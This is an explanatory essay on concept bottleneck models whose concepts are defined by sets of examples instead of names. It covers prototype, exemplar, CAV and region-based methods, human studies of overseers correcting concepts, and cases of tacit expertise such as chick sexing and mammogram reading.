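# Concept bottlenecks whose concepts are defined by examples instead of words

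## What is a concept bottleneck, and what does an overseer gain from named concepts?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts from its input, then predicts an answer from those concepts alone. A CBM for birds might turn a photograph into scores for "striped breast", "crested head" and "white throat", and use those scores to name the species. People build networks this way so that an overseer can see which concepts an answer is based on and change the ones that are wrong. The overseer is the person who inspects, approves or corrects a model's concepts.

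In most CBMs every concept has a name. But experts recognise many things they cannot put into words, and networks learn patterns that no language has a word for. These concepts can instead be defined by a set of examples, such as photographs, image parts or chess positions, and a measure of how similar a new case is to them. Whether an overseer can do as much with such a concept as with a named one depends on what the overseer used the names for.

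Researchers were using the basic design by around 2009, before it had its current name, to recognise faces and animals from attributes that people had chosen. Networks that went straight from pixels to answer later overtook these systems in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea by showing that a modern network could pass through named concepts and stay competitive. The field has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, two of them from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images, which is partly why birds are such a common subject.

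### From photograph to species

Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A large image network turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the picture inside the network. Photographs that the network treats alike have similar lists, but a single number on the list need not correspond to anything a birder would recognise. From the embedding, the network computes a score for each attribute. These 112 scores are the bottleneck, because the last step uses only them to identify the species. For each species, it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the species with the highest total.

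Training needs two losses, a loss being a number that measures how wrong the network is and that training pushes down. The concept loss compares each predicted attribute with its label, and the task loss compares the predicted species with the true one. In joint training the network learns both steps at once, by minimising

L(species) + λ × [L(attribute 1) + L(attribute 2) + … + L(attribute 112)]

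where λ sets how much the attributes count. With λ near zero the network is free to ignore what the attributes mean, and we are back with an ordinary classifier. In sequential training the network learns the attributes first, without regard to species, and only then learns to get from its own predicted attributes to a species. There is also an independent version, in which the species step learns from the true attribute labels instead of the predicted ones.

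On the birds task, the sequential model named the wrong species 24.3% of the time and the joint model 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for a standard network without concepts. Joint training avoided most of the error that the bottleneck added in the sequential model, because it lets the model adjust its attribute predictions slightly to help identify the species (λ was only 0.01 here). On the other task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, both bottleneck models had a slightly lower error than the standard one.

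The joint model's attributes were distorted but still accurate. It got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, slightly fewer than the sequential model. A score can almost always match its label and still carry extra information about the answer, a problem known as leakage.

### What the names are for

An overseer can hope for four benefits from a named bottleneck. She can see which concepts led to a decision, correct a concept's value while the model is in use, and choose the vocabulary before training or veto part of it. Because names have public meanings, other people can also hold her and the model's builders to those meanings. A bottleneck without names might keep some of these benefits and lose others, so we should assess how well named concepts provide each one.

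Reading the concepts is the most familiar benefit. Because the last step is a weighted sum, the overseer can see which attributes raised the score for Savannah sparrow, and by how much. If the answer is wrong, she can also trace the error. The network may have scored a striped breast as plain, or the scores may have been right and the weights bad. Knab and colleagues count this kind of debugging as a separate advantage, alongside explanation and intervention.

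In the simplest kind of intervention, a person changes a concept's value and the model recomputes its answer without retraining. Koh and colleagues report large gains from this. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade that runs from 0 to 3. On the birds, accuracy didn't rise much until several groups of attributes were corrected. A program, rather than a person, made these corrections by looking up the true values in the dataset. Koh and colleagues call the bird result optimistic, since real experts make mistakes.

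The benefit of corrections also depends on how the model was trained. Corrections helped the independent models most, because their last step had been trained on true attribute values, the same kind of input that corrections supply. In one joint x-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse. Training that recovers accuracy can thus make corrections less effective, even though the bottleneck was meant to allow them. Koh and colleagues conclude that neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy is enough to predict how well a model will respond to correction.

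In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 people to see what happens when a human does the correcting. In one, participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart. The CBM had six concepts and was right 80% of the time. Participants without help got 73% right, those who saw only the model's answer got 79%, those who also saw its concepts got 82%, and those who could edit the concepts got 83%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and neither did significantly better than the group that saw only the answer.

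The details are more encouraging than the averages. People edited a concept 33% of the time when the model had it wrong and 5% of the time when the model had it right, as intended. About a third of those who could edit never did. Excluding them raises the group's accuracy to 86%, which is significantly better than with the model's answer alone, but barely (p = .049), and people who edit may be more diligent anyway. The other study asked whether emails were fraudulent and used vaguer concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". Editing didn't improve accuracy in that study, but seeing the concepts helped people resist the model when it was wrong. They judged 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer.

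So the benchmark for a bottleneck without names is lower than the simulations suggest. The benchmark is 83% on sparrows, with a third of overseers never using the controls, and even that result depends on concepts that people can easily identify.

The overseer also benefits from choosing the vocabulary, which happens before there is any decision to read. Suppose that most photographs of one species show it over water. The water is then a confound, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data without being a valid reason for it. A birder who draws up the list of concepts can leave scenery off it. Koh and colleagues tested something similar. They cut the birds out of their photographs, pasted each species onto its own type of background, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 62.7% of the species wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The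 protection is real but far from complete, and water can still influence the score for "webbed feet" even when "water" is not on the list. Koh and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary list of concepts would not be expected to give any protection.

The veto also has to come early, but some newer systems discover their concepts first and name them afterwards. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* that nobody can specify the vocabulary of one such system in advance. An overseer can still strike out a concept she dislikes, but only from a list that someone or something else produced.

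Public meaning gets the least attention of the four, and Knab and colleagues do not list it among the advantages. It is easiest to see in medicine. Koh and colleagues remark that medical tasks are often "normatively defined" by standard concepts. Bone spurs, for example, are part of what osteoarthritis is, and radiologists use them directly to grade it. If a radiologist overrules the model and enters "no bone spur", a colleague can check her entry against the x-ray and a textbook. Neither she nor the company that sold the model set the standard by which their claims about bone spurs are judged.

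Debole and colleagues stress that learned concepts may not match the meaning people give them, so a concept's name can misdescribe what its score measures. The labels can also be wrong. In the bird data, Koh and colleagues set attributes by majority vote within a species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, all crows are labeled as having them. As a result, Bogani and colleagues note, a bird seen from behind may be labeled "striped breast". We can spot this problem because we know what "striped breast" means and can check the label against the image.

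### What naming costs

The most obvious drawback of named concepts is the labour of labelling them. Labelling 112 attributes on each of 11,788 photographs takes about 1.3 million labels, and every concept added later needs another round of labelling. The labels are needed only for training, and they can reduce the amount of training data a model needs. On the x-rays, a sequential CBM did about as well with a quarter of the data as a standard network did with all of it. Still, Debole and colleagues describe expert labels as expensive and seldom available in practice.

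The usual remedy now is to have another model do the labelling. A vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text together, receives a description such as "striped breast" and judges how well each photograph fits it. Knab and colleagues describe recent work as moving this way, often with a language model proposing the concepts too. When Debole and colleagues compared such labels with expert ones, the two could differ considerably, even where experts had written the descriptions, and models often reached correct answers from poor concepts. The more basic limitation here is that a vision-language model of this kind still needs a description, so using one removes the work of labelling by hand but not the dependence on words.

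People also know some things they cannot put into words. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell" and gave the example of riding a bicycle, which we can do without being able to explain how we keep our balance. A few years later he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how.

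The face is the better example here because it involves recognition and not just skill. It is a tacit concept, one that people recognise reliably but cannot put into a rule. Such a concept may well have a name, but a name like "Anna's face" doesn't help anyone who has not seen Anna.

An unnamed concept, by contrast, is one that people could recognise and describe but have no word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, mention the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a warmth and cosiness in company. English has no word for this, but an English speaker can grasp the idea from a sentence or two, and could borrow the Dutch word or invent one. Hewitt and colleagues recommend inventing words, both for human concepts that machines lack and for machine concepts that people have yet to learn.

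Inaccessible concepts are the worst case for an overseer, because people cannot learn to recognise them even from many examples. The closest illustration is the adversarial example, an input with a small change that makes no difference to a person but greatly changes the model's output. Hewitt and colleagues say that people will not be able to reason over these, and that nobody can yet explain why one meaningless word in a prompt may drastically change a model's response. They say this in a position paper, without experimental evidence, and "yet" allows that someone may explain it later. A concept can also be alien to people without being inaccessible. Hewitt and colleagues cite chess grandmasters who learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero. Often the only way to find out whether a concept is unnamed or inaccessible is to try to teach it.

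### Examples in place of the word

The proposal is to define the concept by examples and keep the bottleneck. Suppose a birder sees that a sparrow "looks wrong" for its species but can't say why. The birder sorts out some photographs that have the look and some that lack it, and the network learns to score new photographs by the difference. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes an established technique of this kind, in which a simple classifier separates the embeddings of the two sets and so yields a direction that represents the concept. The score goes into the bottleneck alongside named concepts such as "striped breast", and the last step weighs it like any other, because the calculation doesn't depend on names.

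Examples can also locate a concept inside an ordinary network, but this gives an overseer much less than a bottleneck does. When Koh and colleagues tried to read bird attributes from a standard network after training, they got about 9% of them wrong, against 3% in the bottleneck. More importantly, a concept that can be read from an ordinary network may not affect its answer, and there is no clean way to change the concept and see whether the answer changes. The title of *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) suggests that work on combining examples with bottlenecks is current.

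A named concept gives people a standard outside the training set for judging whether an example is a mistake, like the bird seen from behind. The network doesn't have this standard, because every CBM learns its concepts from examples, and labeled photographs don't give it access to the meaning of "striped breast". When the examples are the definition, it is much less clear what would count as a mistake in them, or who is in a position to identify one.

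Examples are not equally useful for all three kinds of concept. They suit tacit concepts best, because the expert can sort cases even though she cannot state a rule. They may also work well for an unnamed concept, but so may a paragraph of description or a new word. For an inaccessible concept, the network could compute a good score from the examples, but the overseer could study them indefinitely without learning what the score measures.

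## How can a set of examples define a concept that a network computes?

To define a concept, a set of examples needs a measure of similarity and a rule for deciding which new cases belong with the examples. Suppose a birder picks out two photographs of sparrows that "look wrong". A third photograph will resemble them in some ways and differ in others, and the first two don't determine which differences matter. Closeness in the network's embedding measures similarity, but people have to choose the rule, and different rules can classify the same photograph differently.

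For example, if an embedding has only two numbers, each photograph is a point in the plane. Suppose two exemplars, which show the concept, lie at (0,0) and (4,0), and one contrast case, which lacks it, lies at (2,2). Does a new photograph at (2,0.5) show the concept?

### Comparing with the average or with remembered cases

Psychologists devised two of the rules to explain how people sort things into categories. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch argued that some members of a category are more central than others, so that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Her work led to prototype theory, in which people compare a new item with a summary of the category, usually modelled as its average. In 1978 Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed that people instead compare it with the particular members they remember, which is the core of exemplar theory. *Capturing human categorization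 of natural images* puts both theories in a single framework based on the new item's similarity to the category, where they differ only in whether the category is represented by its average or by all its members.

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, built the average into a neural network. The prototype of a concept is the mean of its exemplars' embeddings, and the network scores a new case by its distance from each prototype:

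prototype = (embedding of exemplar 1 + … + embedding of exemplar n) / n

probability of a concept = exp(−distance to its prototype) / [sum of exp(−distance) over all the prototypes]

Here "distance" is the squared straight-line distance. In our example the exemplars average to (2,0), and the contrast case is its own prototype. The new photograph is 0.5 away from the exemplars' prototype and 1.5 away from the contrast case, so the squared distances are 0.25 and 2.25, and the formula gives an 88% probability that the photograph shows the concept. The points equally far from both prototypes form the line y = 1, and every point below that line is inside the concept.

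Averages work well only if the embedding suits them, so Snell and colleagues trained it for the purpose. In each round of training they picked some classes, averaged a few pictures from each, and adjusted the network so that other pictures of the same class landed nearer the right average. They then tested it on five kinds of object that it had never seen. It was right 49.4% of the time with one example of each kind, and 68.2% with five. Picking the nearest example in an ordinary classifier's embedding gave 28.9% and 49.8%. With one example per kind, the average just is that example, so most of the gain must have come from the embedding and from how the network measured distance in it. (ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network, goes further and learns the prototypes themselves during training.)

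Robert Nosofsky's generalised context model turns exemplar theory into a formula. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* sets it out as follows:

distance = w₁ × (difference on dimension 1) + w₂ × (difference on dimension 2) + …

similarity to a stored case = exp(−c × distance)

probability of the concept = total similarity to exemplars / (total similarity to exemplars + total similarity to contrast cases)

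The weights w represent how much attention a person gives to each dimension, and c sets how fast similarity falls off with distance. As *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains, the exponential makes the most similar exemplars contribute most to the total, though the others still contribute.

To compare this with the other rules, we can use straight-line distance. The new photograph is 2.06 from each exemplar and 1.5 from the contrast case. If the nearest case decides, the photograph is outside the concept, although the average put it well inside. The full model's result depends on c. With c = 2, the probability of the concept is 39%, because the contrast case is closest. With c = 1, it is 53%, because two fairly similar exemplars outweigh one closer contrast case. Psychologists choose c by fitting the model to people's behavior, but someone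 who defines a new concept by examples may have no such data.

Adding exemplars can broaden a concept or narrow it, depending on the rule for generalizing from them. *Is Generalization General?* compares Nosofsky's model with a Bayesian theory by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths. In Nosofsky's model, more exemplars tend to broaden the concept because each one adds to the total similarity. In the Bayesian theory, they narrow it because a broader concept would probably have produced some examples outside the range seen so far. So a birder who adds ten more photographs much like her first two could be broadening or narrowing the concept without knowing which, since she may never have seen the rule.

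### A direction that separates the examples

The technique that Lee and colleagues describe, in which a classifier separates two sets of embeddings, doesn't compare new cases with examples at all once the classifier has learned. It comes from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To define "striped", they would gather pictures of striped things and a set of random photographs, run both through a trained network, and fit a flat boundary between the two groups of embeddings. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the exemplars, is the concept activation vector (CAV). A new picture with embedding h counts as striped if

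v · h + b > 0

where v is the CAV, b is a number that fixes where the boundary lies, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results.

Many boundaries can separate the same points. A support vector machine, a common choice, picks the one with the widest gap on either side. In our example, that boundary is the line y = 1, with v = (0,−1) and b = 1. The new photograph scores 0.5, so it is inside.

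Now suppose we leave the exemplars where they are and move the contrast case to (6,0). The widest gap is now around the line x = 5, and v becomes (−1,0), so the concept's direction has turned by 90 degrees. A photograph at (3,4) was well outside the concept before, because it lay above the line y = 1, but it is now inside, because it lies to the left of x = 5. The average rule now gives a different border, the line x = 4, whose points are equally far from the exemplars' average at (2,0) and the contrast case at (6,0). One of the exemplars that define the concept lies exactly on that border.

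A flat boundary also sets no limit on how far the concept extends beyond it. With the contrast case at (2,2), a photograph at (2,−100) would score far higher than either exemplar, though it is nothing like them. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) contrasts such linear models with models that draw a sphere around the centre of a cluster, where a case can be too far away in any direction. A direction suits concepts that come in degrees, such as how striped something is, but it doesn't exclude cases unlike anything in either set.

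Some researchers skip the classifier and subtract one average from the other:

CAV = average embedding of exemplars − average embedding of contrast cases

*ConEx* (2026), a method for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a concept, uses this formula on the grounds that it is more robust to small changes in the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, also recommend it because they found that it gives the most stable direction for a given amount of computation. They add that different methods tend to produce very similar directions.

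A CAV can also help test whether a concept influences a network's answers. Kim and colleagues nudge the embedding of a zebra picture along the "striped" direction and check whether the score for "zebra" rises. They measure the concept's influence as the fraction of zebra pictures for which the score rises, with 0.5 meaning no consistent effect. But a nudge in the embedding may not correspond to any possible change in a photograph.

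### A region when no line will do

A flat boundary may not separate a concept's exemplars from its contrast cases. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last step separates the four species with flat boundaries, so training pushes them apart. The network isn't trained to recognize stripes, however, so tigers and zebras may end up in opposite corners with the lions and cows between them. No flat boundary could then separate the striped animals from the others.

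We can reproduce the problem by moving the contrast case to (2,0), halfway between the exemplars. No straight line then separates the exemplars from the contrast case. Subtracting averages also fails, because the exemplars average to (2,0) too, so the difference is zero.

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They define a concept's density at any point h in the embedding as

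density(h) = average closeness of h to the exemplars − average closeness of h to the contrast cases

where closeness falls off with distance, for instance as exp(−γ × distance²), and γ sets how fast. The concept occupies the region where the density is positive. (In practice they fit a support vector machine that uses the same measure of closeness, which saves comparing each new case with every example.) With the contrast case at (2,0), the region has a separate part around each exemplar. With the contrast case back at (2,2), the photograph at (2,0.5) has negative density and is outside, whatever the value of γ.

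| Rule | (2,0.5), contrast case at (2,2) | (3,4), contrast case at (2,2) | (3,4), contrast case at (6,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest average | inside | outside | inside |
| Nearest single case | outside | outside | inside |
| Widest-gap line | inside | outside | inside |
| Region of positive density | outside | outside | inside |

Crabbé and van der Schaar compared regions with directions (CAVs) on handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 exemplars and 200 contrast cases for each concept. The regions, with their curved boundaries, were substantially more accurate on held-out cases, especially in the later layers of the networks. For the birds, they also compared each method's scores with the share of each species that really has an attribute. The correlation was 0.86 for regions and 0.52 for CAVs, which wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

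That second comparison is a little unfair to CAVs. The region score is the share of a species' photographs that fall inside the region, so it directly estimates what the annotators recorded, whereas the CAV score measures whether the concept pushes the network towards predicting the species. Sometimes a flat boundary is enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar used one to recover the five grades that doctors assign to prostate cancer, with 90% to 100% accuracy, from a network that predicted deaths from the disease, although the network had the two scores from which doctors work out the grade.

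More recent evidence suggests that the worry about stripes is justified. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a yes-or-no marking of a dataset, defined entirely by the samples marked "yes", and study where those samples lie in an embedding. In one layer of CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, the samples for "stripes" formed two clusters at different angles from their average direction, a structure that a single average or direction would hide.

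### What the contrast set decides

When a concept is defined by examples, the contrast set defines it as much as the exemplars do. In our two-dimensional example, moving one contrast case turned the concept's direction by 90 degrees. With real pictures, the contrast set determines what the concept is distinguished from.

Kim and colleagues mostly used random photographs for contrast, so "striped" meant something like "striped compared with images in general". They also built relative CAVs, which compare one concept with related ones, such as brown hair with black hair, or stripes with dots and meshes. A "striped" direction learned against random photographs may respond to any pattern. Dots and meshes are patterns too, so a direction learned against them has to track the stripes. *ConEx* likewise takes its contrast cases from images of the other concepts instead of from random images.

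The results also depend on which random contrast examples are drawn. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the influence score for one concept can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, only because the random photographs were different. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and they found the same pattern with images, text and tables. However, the influence scores often did not stabilize as N grew, because they depend on whether each picture's response is positive or negative, and some responses are close to zero. It is better to average those scores over several runs.

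The 1/N result shows that the direction becomes more stable as we draw more photographs from one collection, but not that another collection would give the same direction. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which CAVs for the same concept, learned from different datasets, pointed in quite different directions. Anyone checking an example-defined concept therefore needs to know where the contrast cases came from as well as how many there were.

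Examples can also easily produce a direction that means nothing. Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images produces a CAV, because an embedding has so many dimensions. Snell and colleagues' embeddings of objects had 1,600 numbers each, and in a space that large a flat boundary can almost always separate 30 pictures from another 30, however they are sorted. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV, typically 500 times, with fresh random photographs each time, and reject the concept if its influence scores are not reliably different from 0.5. Testing the concept on examples held back from training, as Crabbé and van der Schaar did, is a more direct check.

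A concept can pass such tests and still not be the intended one. When Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes, pinstripes came first, perhaps because of the suits and ties. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) also notes that the usual methods compute each CAV separately, so the directions for concepts that occur together in the training data can become entangled. For example, if nearly all the birds with striped breasts also have striped backs, the pictures do little to help the classifier tell the two apart. Contrast cases with a striped back and a plain breast should help, but whoever chooses the examples has to think of including them.

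Leaving out the contrast set removes its influence, but the resulting concept can include contrast cases. Lee and colleagues mention one group that averaged only the exemplars, to reduce the influence of random contrast cases. In the plane, suppose we draw the smallest circle around the exemplars' average, (2,0), that reaches both exemplars. Its radius is 2, so the contrast case at (2,2) also lies on the circle and counts as a member.

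Tang and colleagues got a similar result on a larger scale when they fitted regions to exemplars alone. Each region was a cone around the exemplars' average direction, cut off at the lengths of the shortest and longest embeddings. They fitted it to 50 samples per concept and tested it on 50 others. On average, the regions included about 94% of the new members. Tang and colleagues then drew equal numbers of members and non-members and measured what share of the cases inside a region were members. A region that doesn't discriminate at all scores 0.5, and the 1,000 visual concepts averaged between 0.50 and 0.55, depending on the network. Groups of related words in a language model did better, at 0.79. Balls and cones without the cut-off gave similar results overall. The regions let in non-members partly because each has to stretch to its most unusual exemplar, and partly because exemplars alone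 carry no information about where the concept should stop.

Contrast cases are harder to choose than exemplars. *One-Way Prototypical Networks* (2019) observes that "everything else" is far more varied than the concept itself, so a handful of random examples is unlikely to represent that variety. A birder who can convey the look she has in mind with a few photographs may need many more to show what doesn't have that look.

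### From example sets to a bottleneck

So far the examples only locate a concept in an embedding. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turn a collection of such concepts into a bottleneck. They start with a network that someone has already trained, freeze it, and learn one CAV per concept from exemplars and contrast cases. For each new picture they compute

score for concept i = (h · vᵢ) / (vᵢ · vᵢ)

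where h is the picture's embedding and vᵢ is the CAV. The score measures how far the picture lies along the concept's direction. The last step is again a weighted sum of these scores alone. Training this step includes a penalty on the weights that pushes many of them to zero, so that each answer depends on fewer concepts.

The score uses only the direction of the CAV and ignores b, the position of the boundary. In our plane, a photograph's score would be the negative of its height if the contrast case were at (2,2), and the negative of its horizontal position if the contrast case were at (6,0). The same two exemplars could therefore produce either of two unrelated scores in the bottleneck, depending on the contrast case, and an overseer who looked only at the exemplars could not tell which one the model was using.

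Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 50 pairs of images per concept. Except in the bird task, they took these images from datasets other than the one they wanted to classify, so the training data needed no concept labels. The bird task had 112 attributes, so it required at most 11,200 judgements. They report that a standard CBM needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar performance.

The post-hoc bottleneck loses less accuracy when its concepts cover the task. On the birds, it identified the species correctly 58.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the original network. On a set of everyday images with 100 classes, its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 70.1%, apparently because its 170 general concepts could not distinguish such fine-grained classes. On skin lesions, it used only eight concepts, including "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma. It ranked a random malignant lesion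 above a random benign one 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the original. On a second collection of skin images, the figures were 73.6% and 82.1%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both skin results as matching the original network, which is fair for the first but overstates the second.

Another version recovers most of the lost accuracy by giving the last step the embedding as well as the concept scores. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes this version as less faithful to the bottleneck, since information can reach the answer without passing through any concept.

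Yuksekgonul and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison of examples with words. CLIP places text and pictures in the same embedding space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as a concept's direction without any pictures. On the 100-class task, accuracy was 60.0% with directions from words and 52.0% with directions from examples. The words had an advantage because there were 527 of them and Yuksekgonul and colleagues had chosen them to fit the classes. The researchers considered CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as blue-whitish veils, so examples are most useful for concepts whose names a general model represents poorly.

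The number of examples a concept needs varies. Snell and colleagues used only one to five per class because they had trained the embedding for that purpose. In an ordinary network, Kim and colleagues got results from as few as 30 exemplars. An expert could sort fifty pairs in about an afternoon, so the method is practical even for a concept that only one person can recognise. But nearly all of the concepts in these experiments had names before anyone collected examples of them. Kim and colleagues could use a search engine, and Tang and colleagues relied on labels that annotators had already attached to parts of each picture. A birder who thinks a sparrow "looks wrong" has nothing to search for and has to choose every exemplar and contrast case by their own judgement.

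## Can experts pass on by example what they cannot put into words?

Experts can pass on some of what they know by sorting cases or marking pictures, and both neural networks and people have learned this way. But an expert who can't state a rule may still be using one. A birder who thinks a sparrow "looks wrong" could be responding to something too diffuse for words, or to a simple feature she has never had to describe. The difference matters because an overseer can check a stated rule far more easily than a set of photographs.

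### The one-minute lesson in chick sexing

Egg producers want to remove male chicks as early as possible, so they employ professional sexers who can tell the sexes apart within a day of hatching. The skill is a common example of tacit knowledge. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide, and that they look at a chick's rear end and just see that it is male or female.

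Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what professional chick sexers were seeing. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. They learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked their answers, and said they took two to six years to reach their best. Examples with corrections were therefore enough to pass on the skill, though the process was slow.

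Biederman and Shiffrar asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the critical area in 18 photographs. He circled the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. When the researchers compared the circled areas, they noticed that the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They drew the shapes for Carlson, and he agreed that these distinguished the sexes.

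They then wrote the rule on a single sheet, explaining where to look and what shape to look for, and added a few sketches. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing sorted the 18 photographs and got 60.5% right. About half spent a minute reading the sheet, tried again, and got 84%. The others tried again without it, and their score fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who had done the job for 24 years on average, scored 72% on the same photographs.

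Biederman and Shiffrar think it highly unlikely that their novices, after a minute with the sheet, could match professionals with 24 years of practice on the job. The photographs came from a collection of rare and difficult types. If we weight the types by how common they are, the professionals score 84% and the instructed novices 90%. Professionals can also press on a live bird to make the bead change shape, which is impossible with a photograph.

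The novices' mistakes are better evidence of what they learned than their scores are. Before the lesson, how hard novices found each photograph was only weakly correlated with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices had probably learned from the sheet to use much the same cue as the professionals.

The professionals' knowledge was therefore less tacit than it seemed. Some of them already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". Carlson could also point to the right places, but an outsider had to compare them to find the rule. Anyone who plans to define a concept by examples should probably first try to find a rule this way.

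Still, the rule doesn't cover every chick. The sexers also spoke of matching birds to "types". One counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard there were over 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers need to match a chick to remembered cases when its bead doesn't have the usual shape. A bottleneck could similarly use a named concept for the common cases and exemplars for the rest.

### A half-second look at a mammogram

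Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram looks bad as soon as it appears, before they have found anything wrong with it. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four experiments that tested this with 49 breast radiologists. Each radiologist saw an image for half a second, then rated how abnormal it was. In three of the experiments, they also clicked on an outline of the breast to show where the abnormality was most likely to be.

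One of the researchers told WBUR (2016), a Boston radio station, that the radiologists were right about 75% of the time when half the images showed cancer. But they couldn't locate the cancer. In the first experiment, 21% of their clicks landed in the region around it, compared with 18% for random clicks.

The other experiments suggest why the radiologists couldn't point to it. Evans and colleagues used a statistic called d′ to measure how well the ratings separated abnormal images from normal ones. It is 0 for guessing and was about 1.1 for whole mammograms. When radiologists saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, d′ was still 0.59. For small tumour-free patches from either breast of a woman with cancer, it was between 0.33 and 0.40. Removing the coarse detail made little difference, but removing the fine detail cut d′ from 1.06 to 0.26. The radiologists seem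 to respond to a fine texture that runs through both breasts, so they have no single spot to circle the way Carlson circled the bead.

The ability comes with training, since Evans and colleagues had earlier found that non-experts perform at chance. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found that radiologists did better than untrained people, though the signal was weak. *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* reports that radiologists did better than chance on mammograms that doctors had passed as normal two years before they diagnosed cancer.

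This is a stronger case of tacit knowledge than chick sexing, but it is not conclusive. Evans and colleagues showed that radiologists can't locate the signal after a half-second look. But they didn't ask the radiologists to describe it, or compare the suspicious images side by side as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chicks, so someone may yet find the rule. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* takes a step toward it by linking the first impression to image properties that a computer can measure. A formula for texture might not help radiologists explain their judgments, but it would give other people something definite to check.

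### Teaching by marking and sorting

An expert can also pass on knowledge by pointing, as Carlson did, and a network can learn directly from that. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a part-prototype network that classifies the edge of a breast mass as sharp, fuzzy or spiky by comparing parts of a mammogram with learned prototypes of each type. They first tried ProtoPNet unchanged. It was accurate, but only about half of the area where its prototypes responded most strongly lay inside the mass. The rest was surrounding tissue, which should not have affected the answer.

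So a radiologist marked the part of the edge that mattered on a small set of images, 30 in all. During training, the researchers added a penalty for each prototype:

penalty = response outside the marked area, on images of the prototype's own type + response anywhere, on images of other types

The share of the strongest response that fell inside the mass rose from 51% to 94%, and the share inside the radiologist's marks rose from 24% to 41%. The network also became slightly better at telling the three types apart, though this may be due to another change that let each prototype match several places in an image instead of one.

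By marking the images, the radiologist showed the network where to look without explaining what makes an edge look spiky. This method suits anything an expert can point to in an image. It wouldn't work for the signal that Evans and colleagues studied, because an expert can only sort whole images by it.

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a network built for intensive care that classifies EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The network learned a set of prototypes from about 50,000 short recordings that 124 raters had sorted into six patterns, including seizure. Each prototype is a real recording on which at least 20 experts had voted, and some represent cases halfway between two patterns.

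Eight medical professionals then sorted 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. They included a nurse and an EEG technician, but nobody with specialist training in reading EEGs. With help, they saw one similar prototype beside each new recording and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six patterns. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight improved.

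The experts clearly passed on their sorting to the non-experts, but the examples may have contributed little. The bar chart more or less gave the answer, and nobody saw the chart without the prototype. In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow study, seeing a model's concepts as well as its answer had no significant benefit over seeing the answer alone. The experts had also largely agreed on the 100 recordings, so these were probably easier than most. All seven people who answered a survey felt they had become better at identifying the patterns after the stage with help, but that is only their impression.

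Barnett and colleagues mention another limitation, which affects anything defined by similarity. When the network treats two recordings as alike, the clinician still has to work out how much qualities such as wave height or the distance between peaks contributed to the match.

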